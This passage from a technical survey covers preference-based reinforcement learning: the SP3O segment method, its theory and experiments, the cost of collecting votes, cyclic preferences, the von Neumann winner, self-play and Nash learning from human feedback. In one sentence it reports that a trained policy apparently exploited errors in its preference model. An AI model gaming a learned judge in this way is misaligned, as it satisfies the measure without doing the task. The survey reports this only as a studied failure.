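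A segment may also score well because it started in a favourable position. The regret model corrects for this by subtracting the value of the starting state, but SP3O's model doesn't. Leaving it out does no harm on average, since the starting state doesn't depend on the actions that follow it, but it makes the votes a noisier guide to which actions were good.

If 31 of 50 judges prefer the first segment, its share is 0.62, and the estimated difference is $D = \log(0.62/0.38) = 0.49$. Estimates from 50 votes are rough, and $D$ is typically off by about 0.28 when two segments are equally good.

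### Reusing the votes safely

After the first gradient step of a round, the policy $\pi_\theta$ is no longer the one that produced the segments. SP3O corrects for this with importance weighting, which gives each segment a weight according to how much more or less likely the new policy is to take the same actions:

$$w_\theta(\sigma) = \prod_{k=1}^{L} \frac{\pi_\theta(a_k \mid s_k)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_k \mid s_k)}.$$

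The environment's transition probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel, so the algorithm doesn't need them. If the new policy makes each action in a segment 5% more likely, a 5-step segment has a weight of 1.28 and a 50-step segment 11.5, so a few long segments can dominate an update.

To limit this, SP3O borrows clipping from PPO. Write $\bar w$ for the weight with each step's ratio held between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, and $\theta'$ for the parameters before the latest gradient step. The loss is

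$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N_p}\sum_{n=1}^{N_p} \min\Big( D_n\, w_\theta(\sigma_n^1)\, w_{\theta'}(\sigma_n^2),\;\; D_n\, \bar w_\theta(\sigma_n^1)\, \bar w_{\theta'}(\sigma_n^2) \Big),$$

where $N_p$ is the number of pairs and $D_n$ is the estimated difference for pair $n$. When the first segment is better, training raises the probability of its actions, but the loss stops rewarding this once the ratios reach $1+\varepsilon$. When the first segment is worse, the same happens at $1-\varepsilon$. The experiments used $\varepsilon = 0.2$. The limit applies to each step separately, so a 20-step segment can still become up to 38 times as likely before the clipping stops the change.

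Only the first segment's weight changes with $\theta$, so the implementation uses every pair twice, reversing the order and flipping the sign of $D$ the second time. Reusing the pairs requires no further votes.

### Why segments can replace whole trajectories

Theorem 1 shows that comparing segments can improve the policy for the whole task. Assmus and colleagues define a shorter task that lasts $L$ steps. It starts where the sampled segments start, and its last reward is the true value of $Q$ under the reference policy, which stands for everything that would follow. Let $J_L$ be the expected return in this short task, and let $\pi'$ be any fixed policy. If $\pi_{\text{ref}} = \pi_\theta$, then

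$$\nabla J(\pi_\theta) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma^L}\,\nabla\big(J_L(\pi_\theta) - J_L(\pi')\big).$$

The two gradients differ only by a positive constant factor, which is 5.5 for $\gamma = 0.99$ and $L = 20$. The step size can absorb this factor.

The proof uses the policy gradient theorem. Under this theorem, the gradient depends only on how often the policy visits each state, with later visits counting less, and on the long-run value of each action in that state. The short task preserves the visit frequencies by drawing later segments less often, and its final reward preserves the action values.

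The theorem holds exactly only at the start of each round, before the policy moves away from the reference, and it assumes $Q$ is accurate. In the robot experiments, the researchers sampled segments uniformly because they measured total reward without discounting, so the theorem applies only approximately there.

### How long should a segment be?

Longer segments depend less on the judge's guess about the future, but the judge can compare fewer of them in the same amount of viewing. Proposition 1 expresses this as a bound on the error in the estimated value of a policy:

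$$\text{error} \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{L\,\log(2/\delta)}{N}} + \gamma^{L-1}\nu.$$

$N$ is the number of timesteps the judge watches per update, and the bound holds with probability $1-\delta$. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ the largest possible return is 100. In this example, the judge's guess can be off by up to 20, and $\delta = 0.05$. Forty-five pairs of 1,000-step trajectories contain 90,000 timesteps. The last column repeats the calculation for a sixteenth as many timesteps.

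| Segment length | Sampling error | Error from the judge's guess | Total, 90,000 timesteps | Total, 5,625 timesteps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 20.0 | 20.6 | 22.6 |
| 20 | 2.9 | 16.5 | 19.4 | 28.0 |
| 100 | 6.4 | 7.4 | 13.8 | 33.0 |
| 200 | 9.1 | 2.7 | 11.8 | 38.9 |
| 500 | 14.3 | 0.1 | 14.4 | 57.4 |

With the larger budget, the bound is lowest at around 200 steps. With the smaller budget, sampling error matters so much that single steps are best.

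These lengths are a poor guide in practice because the bound leaves out the noise that importance weighting adds to long segments. It also treats all segments as independent, but when 45 pairs are drawn from 10 trajectories, the judge sees the same 10,000 timesteps nine times.

An experiment supported the general prediction. On the half-cheetah task with 1,000-step episodes, Assmus and colleagues tried segments of 5 to 40 steps with six budgets, ranging from one-sixteenth to twice the usual number of timesteps. Over 4,000 runs, the best segment length rose steadily with the budget.

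### Robot control

The main experiment compared SP3O with online DPO, P3O and ZPG on three simulated robots. Each method trained a policy from scratch for 100 updates, with 10 new trajectories per update. The researchers varied the time horizon (the length of an episode), measured the average reward per step, and averaged every result over 100 runs.

| Robot | Improved with a longer horizon | Stayed about the same | Got worse |
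|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | SP3O, online DPO | P3O | ZPG |
| Half-cheetah | none | SP3O, P3O | online DPO, ZPG |
| Swimmer | SP3O | none | online DPO, P3O, ZPG |

SP3O ran with segments of 5, 20 and 50 steps. At the longest horizon, for every robot, at least one of these versions beat all the other methods. This supports the main claim that segments help more as tasks get longer, although a developer wouldn't know in advance which length to choose. The experiment left out robots whose episodes often end early, for instance because they fall over.

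The simulated judge also had more information than a person would. It estimated what would follow a segment by adding up the actual rewards from the rest of the recorded trajectory, so its verdict on a 20-step clip could reflect hundreds of steps that a human judge wouldn't have seen. But the researchers also scaled the judge's reliability so that long trajectories were no harder to compare than short ones, which favoured the trajectory methods because people probably do find long trajectories harder to compare.

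None of the competitors trained a reward model, so the results don't show whether SP3O can match the approach it is meant to replace.

### Making a language model less toxic

The second test fine-tuned GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters, to write less toxic text. At each of 2,000 training steps, the model wrote two continuations of up to 64 tokens for each of eight prompts chosen to provoke toxic replies. Online DPO and P3O compared the two whole continuations, while SP3O split them into sentences and paired the sentences at random. Detoxify, a classifier, gave each text a toxicity score between 0 and 1. The less toxic text in a pair won if its score was at least 0.05 lower, and otherwise the pair went unused.

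Assmus and colleagues measured how toxic the model was at each distance from the original model. SP3O did better than online DPO and about as well as P3O. With longer continuations of 128 or 256 tokens, SP3O needed fewer training steps to reduce toxicity, while the other two methods needed more. However, toxicity at a given distance from the original model stayed about the same for each method.

This experiment tests less of SP3O than the robot tasks do. Each pair had one verdict, which the algorithm recorded as +1 or −1, so there were no vote shares to convert into differences in return. The classifier scored each sentence separately, without estimating what would come next. The results show that a pairwise policy gradient works with sentences, but they provide little evidence about the preference model behind the theory.

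### Counting the votes

In the robot experiment, online DPO and P3O compared every pair of the 10 trajectories, which makes 45 pairs per update. With 50 votes per pair and 100 updates, each training run used

$$45 \times 50 \times 100 = 225{,}000$$

simulated votes. At four seconds per vote, this would take a person 250 hours, and nobody can judge a 1,000-step trajectory that quickly. Christiano and colleagues trained similar robots with 700 human labels.

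SP3O needs far more votes than that. The researchers gave the judge the same number of timesteps to watch under each method, not the same number of pairs. One pair of 1,000-step trajectories contains as many timesteps as 50 pairs of 20-step segments, so SP3O would use about 11 million votes in a run. Each vote requires less viewing, but people still need a moment to understand even a short clip. The 50 votes on a pair would also have to come from different people.

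SP3O needs new comparisons as its policy changes because it has no reward model to apply earlier ones to new trajectories. It uses each batch of votes for a few gradient steps and then discards it, since the votes apply only to behaviour close to the current policy.

Assmus and colleagues acknowledge this limit and restrict their method to situations where feedback is easy to obtain. They suggest a programmed rule or an AI model as the judge. They also consider training a model to predict preferences, but note that such a model could have the same problems as a reward model. Zhang and Ying also list the number of queries as a limitation of ZPG, and propose reusing votes from earlier updates.

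An AI judge makes the method more practical but weakens the case for it. Detoxify is a trained network that scores text, as a reward model does. In the toxicity experiment, SP3O avoided training a reward model only because someone else had already trained Detoxify, and errors in Detoxify's scores would affect the policy just as errors in a reward model would. The method has a clearer advantage when the judge can compare two behaviours reliably but doesn't score them, as with a programmed rule that ranks outcomes.

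### A hidden reward and a logistic link

SP3O needs neither a reward signal nor a reward model, but it assumes that a hidden reward lies behind the votes and that the link function is logistic. If the link is wrong, so are the estimated reward differences. Suppose one segment wins 60% of its votes and another wins 90%. The logistic link makes the second difference 5.4 times as large as the first, while a linear link makes it 4 times as large. SP3O rescales all the differences to a standard spread, which corrects an error in their overall size but not in their proportions. If the true link were linear, training would therefore give too much weight to the most lopsided votes.

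Zhang and Ying's Sign-SZPO avoids this problem by using only the direction of each majority, but it has to compare large batches of trajectories. SP3O compares single segments, so it could overlook rare but serious harm if it used only majorities.

The conversion also hides disagreement between judges. If 60% strongly prefer the faster robot and 40% strongly prefer the safer one, SP3O records a small difference in return, as if everyone had found the two robots nearly equal. Circular majorities are also a problem because no hidden reward can account for them.

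## Cyclic preferences and the von Neumann winner

SP3O, reward models, DPO and CPL assume a hidden reward, so none can represent cyclic preferences. Other methods drop that assumption and need neither a reward signal nor a reward model, though some train a model to predict which of two behaviours a judge would prefer. Without a hidden reward, these methods need another definition of the best policy.

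### How one person's choices can go in a circle

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, studied threshold rules like the one Christiano and colleagues gave the hopper's judges. In his example, an employer choosing between two candidates hires the one with the higher IQ, unless their scores are within 3 points of each other, in which case the employer hires the more experienced one. If three candidates score 120, 122 and 124 and the lower scorers have more experience, the employer prefers the first to the second and the second to the third, but the third to the first.

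Tversky tested the idea on five gambles, ranging from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. The students saw the chances only as sectors of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to pay. Eighteen students took a preliminary test, and the eight whose answers suggested a cycle then made every choice 20 times over five weeks. Six of them chose in cycles, and the result was statistically significant for five. One student took the higher payoff in 75 to 85% of choices between neighbouring gambles, but chose the $4.00 gamble over the $5.00 one 85% of the time.

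In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober objected that such data may come from consistent people whose preferences vary. In their example, a student notices that his adviser prefers meeting place A to B, B to C and C to A, each two thirds of the time. She teaches in a different building on each of three days and always picks the nearer place, so her ranking is consistent within each day but changes from day to day.

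This explanation can be tested. Any consistent ranking agrees with at most two of the three statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". So however often the ranking changes, the percentages of choices that agree with each statement can't add up to more than 200. Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to Tversky's data and to more than 20 other studies, and found violations only about as often as chance would produce them.

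The dispute continues. In *Predictably intransitive preferences*, Butler and Pogrebna (2018) designed lotteries for which cycles could be the most common pattern, even after allowing for consistent but variable preferences. But Birnbaum (2010) found that few people's choices fit threshold rules like the employer's. Stable cycles in one person's preferences are probably uncommon, except in choices designed to produce them.

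For a learning algorithm, though, the adviser is as much of a problem as a judge with a true cycle, because no reward for the three places reproduces her choices unless the algorithm is also given the day as an input.

### Groups and chance

A group's preferences can form a cycle even when each member ranks the options consistently. Suppose one person ranks three answers A, B, C from best to worst, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is called a Condorcet cycle, and it can appear whenever a developer pools comparisons from many people.

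Policies can also form a cycle when a single judge is perfectly consistent. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) gives an example based on dice. One policy produces 2, 4 or 9 with equal probability, another 1, 6 or 8, and another 3, 5 or 7. The judge always prefers the higher number. The first policy beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each in 5 of the 9 possible pairings. All three policies average 5, so the cycle can't be detected from their average returns.

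### A policy that nothing beats

Cycles make step-by-step improvement unreliable. Suppose policy A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 70%, and C beats A 60%. A developer who starts with A and always switches to a policy that beats the current one will move to C, then to B, then back to A, even though each switch looks like an improvement.

Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, proposed aiming for a policy that beats or ties every other policy, and allowing it to choose at random. They named it the von Neumann winner. If it plays option $a$ with probability $w(a)$, the requirement is

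$$\sum_a w(a)\,P(a \succ b) \ge \tfrac{1}{2} \quad \text{for every option } b.$$

In the example, the winner plays A, B and C with probabilities 2/7, 1/7 and 4/7:

| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| always A | 50% | 90% | 40% |
| always B | 10% | 50% | 70% |
| always C | 60% | 30% | 50% |
| A 2/7, B 1/7, C 4/7 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In a three-way cycle, each option's weight in the von Neumann winner is proportional to the margin between the other two. A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time and C beats A 60% of the time, so the margins over an even score are 40, 20 and 10 points. C therefore gets 40 parts of the weight, A gets 20 and B gets 10. If A improved so that it always beat B, A's share would fall from 29% to 25% even though A had become stronger. C's share would rise to 62.5%, because B, the only option that usually beats C, would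 be less useful.

The percentages in the example add up to 220, so at least some of the judges must have cyclic preferences themselves.

In this example, a reward model fitted to equal numbers of all three comparisons would give A the highest reward, since A has the highest average win rate. The trained policy would then always play A and lose to C 60% of the time. Munos and colleagues prove that when preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, the fitted reward also depends on which pairs the data contain. If the policy that generated the data had played C 80% of the time and A and B 10% each, the reward model would give B the highest reward, even though B loses to A 90% of the time.

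### Why there is always a winner

Comparing policies can be treated as a game in which two players each choose a policy, possibly at random, and the player whose behaviour the judge prefers gains 1 while the other loses 1. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that this game has a value $v$, meaning that the first player can guarantee an average of at least $v$ and the second can hold the first to at most $v$. Both players have the same options and rules, so the second can also guarantee at least $v$. Their gains sum to zero, so $v = 0$. A strategy that guarantees an average of at least 0 wins at least half its comparisons against every opponent, so it is a von Neumann winner. If both players use it, neither can gain by switching, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

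Before the von Neumann winner had that name, Germain Kreweras described it as a voting rule in 1965 and Peter Fishburn studied it as one in 1984. Social choice theorists call it a maximal lottery. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) uses the same equilibrium to rank AI agents when people's collective preferences are cyclic.

If a single option beats all the others, it is the only von Neumann winner. If none does, an alternative is the Copeland winner, the option that beats the most others, but Dudík and colleagues show that duplicates can change which option that is. In the example, A, B and C each beat one rival. If a second answer that rewords A is added, C beats two rivals and becomes the Copeland winner. The von Neumann winner only splits A's probability of 2/7 between the two versions. This matters for language models, which can phrase the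 same answer in many ways.

### Winning often and scoring high

The von Neumann winner is defined without a hidden reward, but when one exists, the winner can have a lower average reward than another policy. Suppose one policy always earns 5, and another earns 0 with probability 0.6 and 20 with probability 0.4. A judge who follows the Bradley–Terry model prefers 5 to 0 about 99% of the time and almost never prefers 5 to 20. The first policy therefore wins about 60% of comparisons and is the von Neumann winner of this pair, although the second averages 8.

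Wang and colleagues state that maximizing reward and winning comparisons agree as goals if a hidden reward exists and the transitions are deterministic. A policy can then produce the best trajectory every time, and that trajectory beats or ties all others. This covers a language model that is free to choose any answer. But Munos and colleagues show that the goals can conflict when the policy is restricted. Suppose three answers have rewards of 0, 2.20 and 0.69, and the policy must give the first answer twice the probability of the second. Mixing the first two gives an average reward of 0.73, while always giving the third yields only 0.69. Yet the third answer wins 50.5% of comparisons with the mixture. A strong KL penalty can restrict the policy in this way.

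Which goal is better depends on the task. Someone comparing two chatbots may care only about which one gives the better answer more often. In medicine, counting wins can favour a treatment that occasionally kills, the same weakness as the sign test in the 2012 cancer study.

### Two copies of the environment

For tasks with many steps, Wang and colleagues turned the search for a von Neumann winner into a Markov game, which is a Markov decision process with two players. Unlike their Preference-to-Reward interface, this construction doesn't require a hidden reward. Each player acts in its own copy of the environment and sees only that copy, so neither can react to the other. At the end, the first player receives the probability that the judge prefers its trajectory, and the second receives one minus that probability. If the two policies are in equilibrium, each is a von Neumann winner in the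 original task.

The problem is much easier when the judge looks only at how the episodes end. Each final state then has an ordinary reward for a player, equal to its chance of beating whatever the opponent produces. This reward changes as the opponent learns, so each player runs an existing algorithm for "adversarial" MDPs, in which rewards may change arbitrarily between episodes. After every episode the judge makes one comparison, and the winner's algorithm receives a reward of 1 for the last step while the loser's receives 0. If each algorithm's learning regret grows as the square root of the number of episodes, getting within $\epsilon$ of a von Neumann winner takes on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ episodes.

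A judge who wants two rooms cleaned the same way has to see the whole trajectory. For such cases, Wang and colleagues adapted an algorithm that keeps every model of the environment that fits the data well and plans optimistically among them. The algorithm has a guaranteed limit on the number of episodes it needs. However, they describe the computation as efficient only for the final-state method, and only in problems that are small or have a linear structure.

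Kaufmann and colleagues credit Wang's group as the first to consider this kind of learning. But Wang and colleagues point to a 2022 algorithm by Xiaoyu Chen's group that also finds a von Neumann winner, though it is generally too slow to run.

### One player is enough

Training two policies against each other takes twice the memory and is often unstable. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) proved in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that one policy is enough. If both players start with the same policy and use the same learning rule, they get the same feedback because the game is symmetric, so they make the same updates and remain identical.

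Their method, self-play preference optimization (SPO), rewards each trajectory for how often it beats the policy's own recent trajectories:

1. Run the current policy to produce a trajectory.
2. Have the judge compare it with a queue of recent trajectories, typically 10 to 100 of them.
3. Use the average result as the trajectory's reward, and divide it equally among the steps.
4. Update the policy with a standard algorithm such as PPO, and replace the oldest trajectory in the queue with the new one.

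In the example with A, B and C, when the policy plays all three equally often, A wins most, so training makes it play A more. Once it mostly plays A, C earns the highest reward, and once it mostly plays C, B does. Because the policy keeps cycling, the guarantee applies to the average of all the policies produced during training. The error of that average shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds, or roughly as $1/T$ if one policy clearly beats all the others.

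SPO uses no reward signal, trains no reward model and assumes no hidden reward. It does score each trajectory, but the score only measures how well the trajectory does against the current policy, so it changes as the policy changes.

### Experiments with self-play

Swamy and colleagues first tested SPO on three groups of simulated judges comparing three options. Each judge ranked the options consistently, but their combined preferences formed a cycle. For many group sizes, SPO learned the von Neumann winner almost exactly. An agent trained on a reward model usually ended up choosing a single option.

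In another test, a four-legged robot walked on a plane divided into eight wedges that met at the centre. A run lost to runs that ended in the wedge just ahead of its own, and between runs that ended in the same wedge, the one further from the centre won. By symmetry, the von Neumann winner should spread its end points evenly over the wedges. During training, the robot's end points traced full circles, but at any one moment it was heading in a particular direction. If a developer kept only the last policy, another policy could easily beat it.

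The remaining tests used simulated robots and no cycles. Each compared SPO with a reward model that kept receiving new comparisons:

| How the judge compared trajectories | Result |
|---|---|
| by total reward | SPO matched or beat the reward model |
| by total reward, with some answers reversed at random | similar in some tasks, SPO noticeably worse in others |
| by total reward, with a limit on the reward in the last quarter | SPO consistently learned to earn most of its reward early; the reward model often didn't |

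The reward model helped with noisy answers because it averaged over many of them. It was at a disadvantage in the last test because it scored single steps and couldn't represent a limit that applied only to the last quarter. In every test the judge was a program with no limit on queries, so the results don't show how SPO compares when labels are scarce.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, developed a version for language models. They first train a preference model, which reads a prompt and two answers and predicts the probability that a randomly chosen person would prefer the first. They then look for the equilibrium of a game with a KL penalty for each player:

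$$P_\tau(\pi \succ \pi') = P(\pi \succ \pi') - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The number $\tau$ sets the size of the penalty. With the penalty, the game has exactly one equilibrium, a policy that wins or ties against every other policy when the penalties are included. This approach does not need a reward signal or assume a hidden reward. Its preference model replaces the reward model and can represent cycles because it compares answers instead of scoring each one separately.

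An average of past policies is impractical for language models, since it means storing every version. The algorithm Nash-MD avoids this by having the current policy compete against a mixture of itself and the reference policy,

$$\tilde\pi_t(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\tau}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\eta\tau}, \qquad \pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \tilde\pi_t(y)\; e^{\eta P(y \succ \tilde\pi_t)},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The pull towards the reference policy damps the circling, so the latest policy itself converges to the equilibrium. With suitably decreasing steps, its KL divergence from the equilibrium after $T$ steps is at most about $8/(\tau^2 T)$. The experiments used a simpler gradient version with $\tau = 0.008$ and 10,000 steps. At those values the bound is 12.5, which is too loose to guarantee anything useful.

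The task was to summarise Reddit posts, with about 93,000 human comparisons as training data. On test data the preference model matched human choices about 78% of the time, and a reward model of the same size about 76%. A much larger language model, PaLM 2, judged the trained policies. The table shows how the policies' results depended on the opponent they trained against.

| Share of the starting model in the opponent | Wins against the starting model | Wins against reward-model training |
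|---|---|---|
| 0 (pure self-play) | 98.3% | 48.9% |
| 0.125 | 98.2% | 59.8% |
| 0.375 | 98.7% | 56.1% |
| 0.75 | 96.5% | 28.4% |
| 1 (only the starting model) | 94.3% | 14.8% |

The policy in the last row was trained only to beat the starting model, yet it was the worst of the five at doing so. Munos and colleagues suspect that it exploited errors in the preference model, much as policies exploit errors in a reward model. They warn against reading the 59.8% as proof that Nash learning is better, since the two approaches used different learned models. The preference model was slightly more accurate, and the 0.125 setting was the best of several they tried.

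### Developments in 2025 and 2026

Later work has mostly looked for simpler training methods and new uses. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) studies direct Nash optimization, which solves the game in repeated rounds of training. In the original 2024 work's largest run, a 7-billion-parameter model won 33% of comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo, after a correction for length, on the instruction-following benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0. GPT-4 Turbo also supplied the verdicts and example answers for training, so we can't tell from the score how much the game itself contributed.

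*Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies the game with KL penalties to diffusion models. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) adds risk sensitivity, which plain win rates lack.

Other work addresses the computation needed to compare answers in pairs. A reward model can score 16 answers in 16 runs, while a model that reads two answers at a time needs 120 runs to compare them all. SPO needs at least two answers to every prompt to calculate any reward, which Swamy and colleagues list as a limitation. The General Preference Model (2025) represents each answer by several numbers instead of one. It uses these numbers to calculate a score for each pair, and the score changes sign when the two answers swap places. This takes one run per answer but can still represent cycles. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) builds on this idea by separating preferences into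 a part that fits a ranking and a cyclic part.

### Is it acceptable to choose at random?

The mixture is unbeatable only on average, before a treatment is drawn. In the example, a patient who received treatment B could fairly complain, since judges prefer A to B nine times out of ten, and a hospital would find it hard to defend choosing between treatments by lot.

Random choice is less strange in a language model, which usually samples its answers anyway. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the spread of probability as a record of unresolved disagreement. Munos and colleagues argue that it also reflects a diverse population better. In their example, three groups make up 32%, 34% and 34% of people, and their preferences together form a cycle. The equilibrium gives the three answers probabilities of 34%, 34% and 32%, while maximising a fitted reward always gives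 the same answer.

The contrast is weaker in practice, because the fitted rewards in this example are almost equal. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference policy that gives the answers equal probability, ordinary training with a KL penalty would give them probabilities of about 38%, 29% and 33%. The von Neumann winner protects minorities only when there is a cycle. If 51% of people prefer one of two answers and 49% prefer the other, it always gives the majority's answer.

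### Are the cycles large enough to matter?

When a three-way cycle comes from people who each have a consistent ranking, its three win percentages add up to at most 200, so the smallest is at most 67%. Some single option therefore loses to its strongest rival no more than two thirds of the time. Randomising among the options lowers that limit to one half, a useful but modest improvement.

Dudík and colleagues measured how often cycles prevent a single winner, using simulated user clicks and 136 ways of ranking search results. The probability that one ranker beat all the others fell rapidly as they compared more rankers. But in more than a million samples, no winning mixture used more than five rankers, and the vast majority used one or three.

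The evidence for cycles among language models is weaker. Among the 14 models that Munos and colleagues compared, the one with the 0.125 setting beat all 13 others, so no mixture was necessary. Three of the others formed a cycle. The model with averaged parameters beat the one trained with a reward model 51.0% of the time, the reward-trained model beat the self-play model 51.1% of the time, and the self-play model beat the averaged model 51.2% of the time, but all three margins are within the sampling error of 2.3 points. Because these win rates compare trained models and were judged by another model, they don't show how often people's comparisons of individual answers are cyclic.
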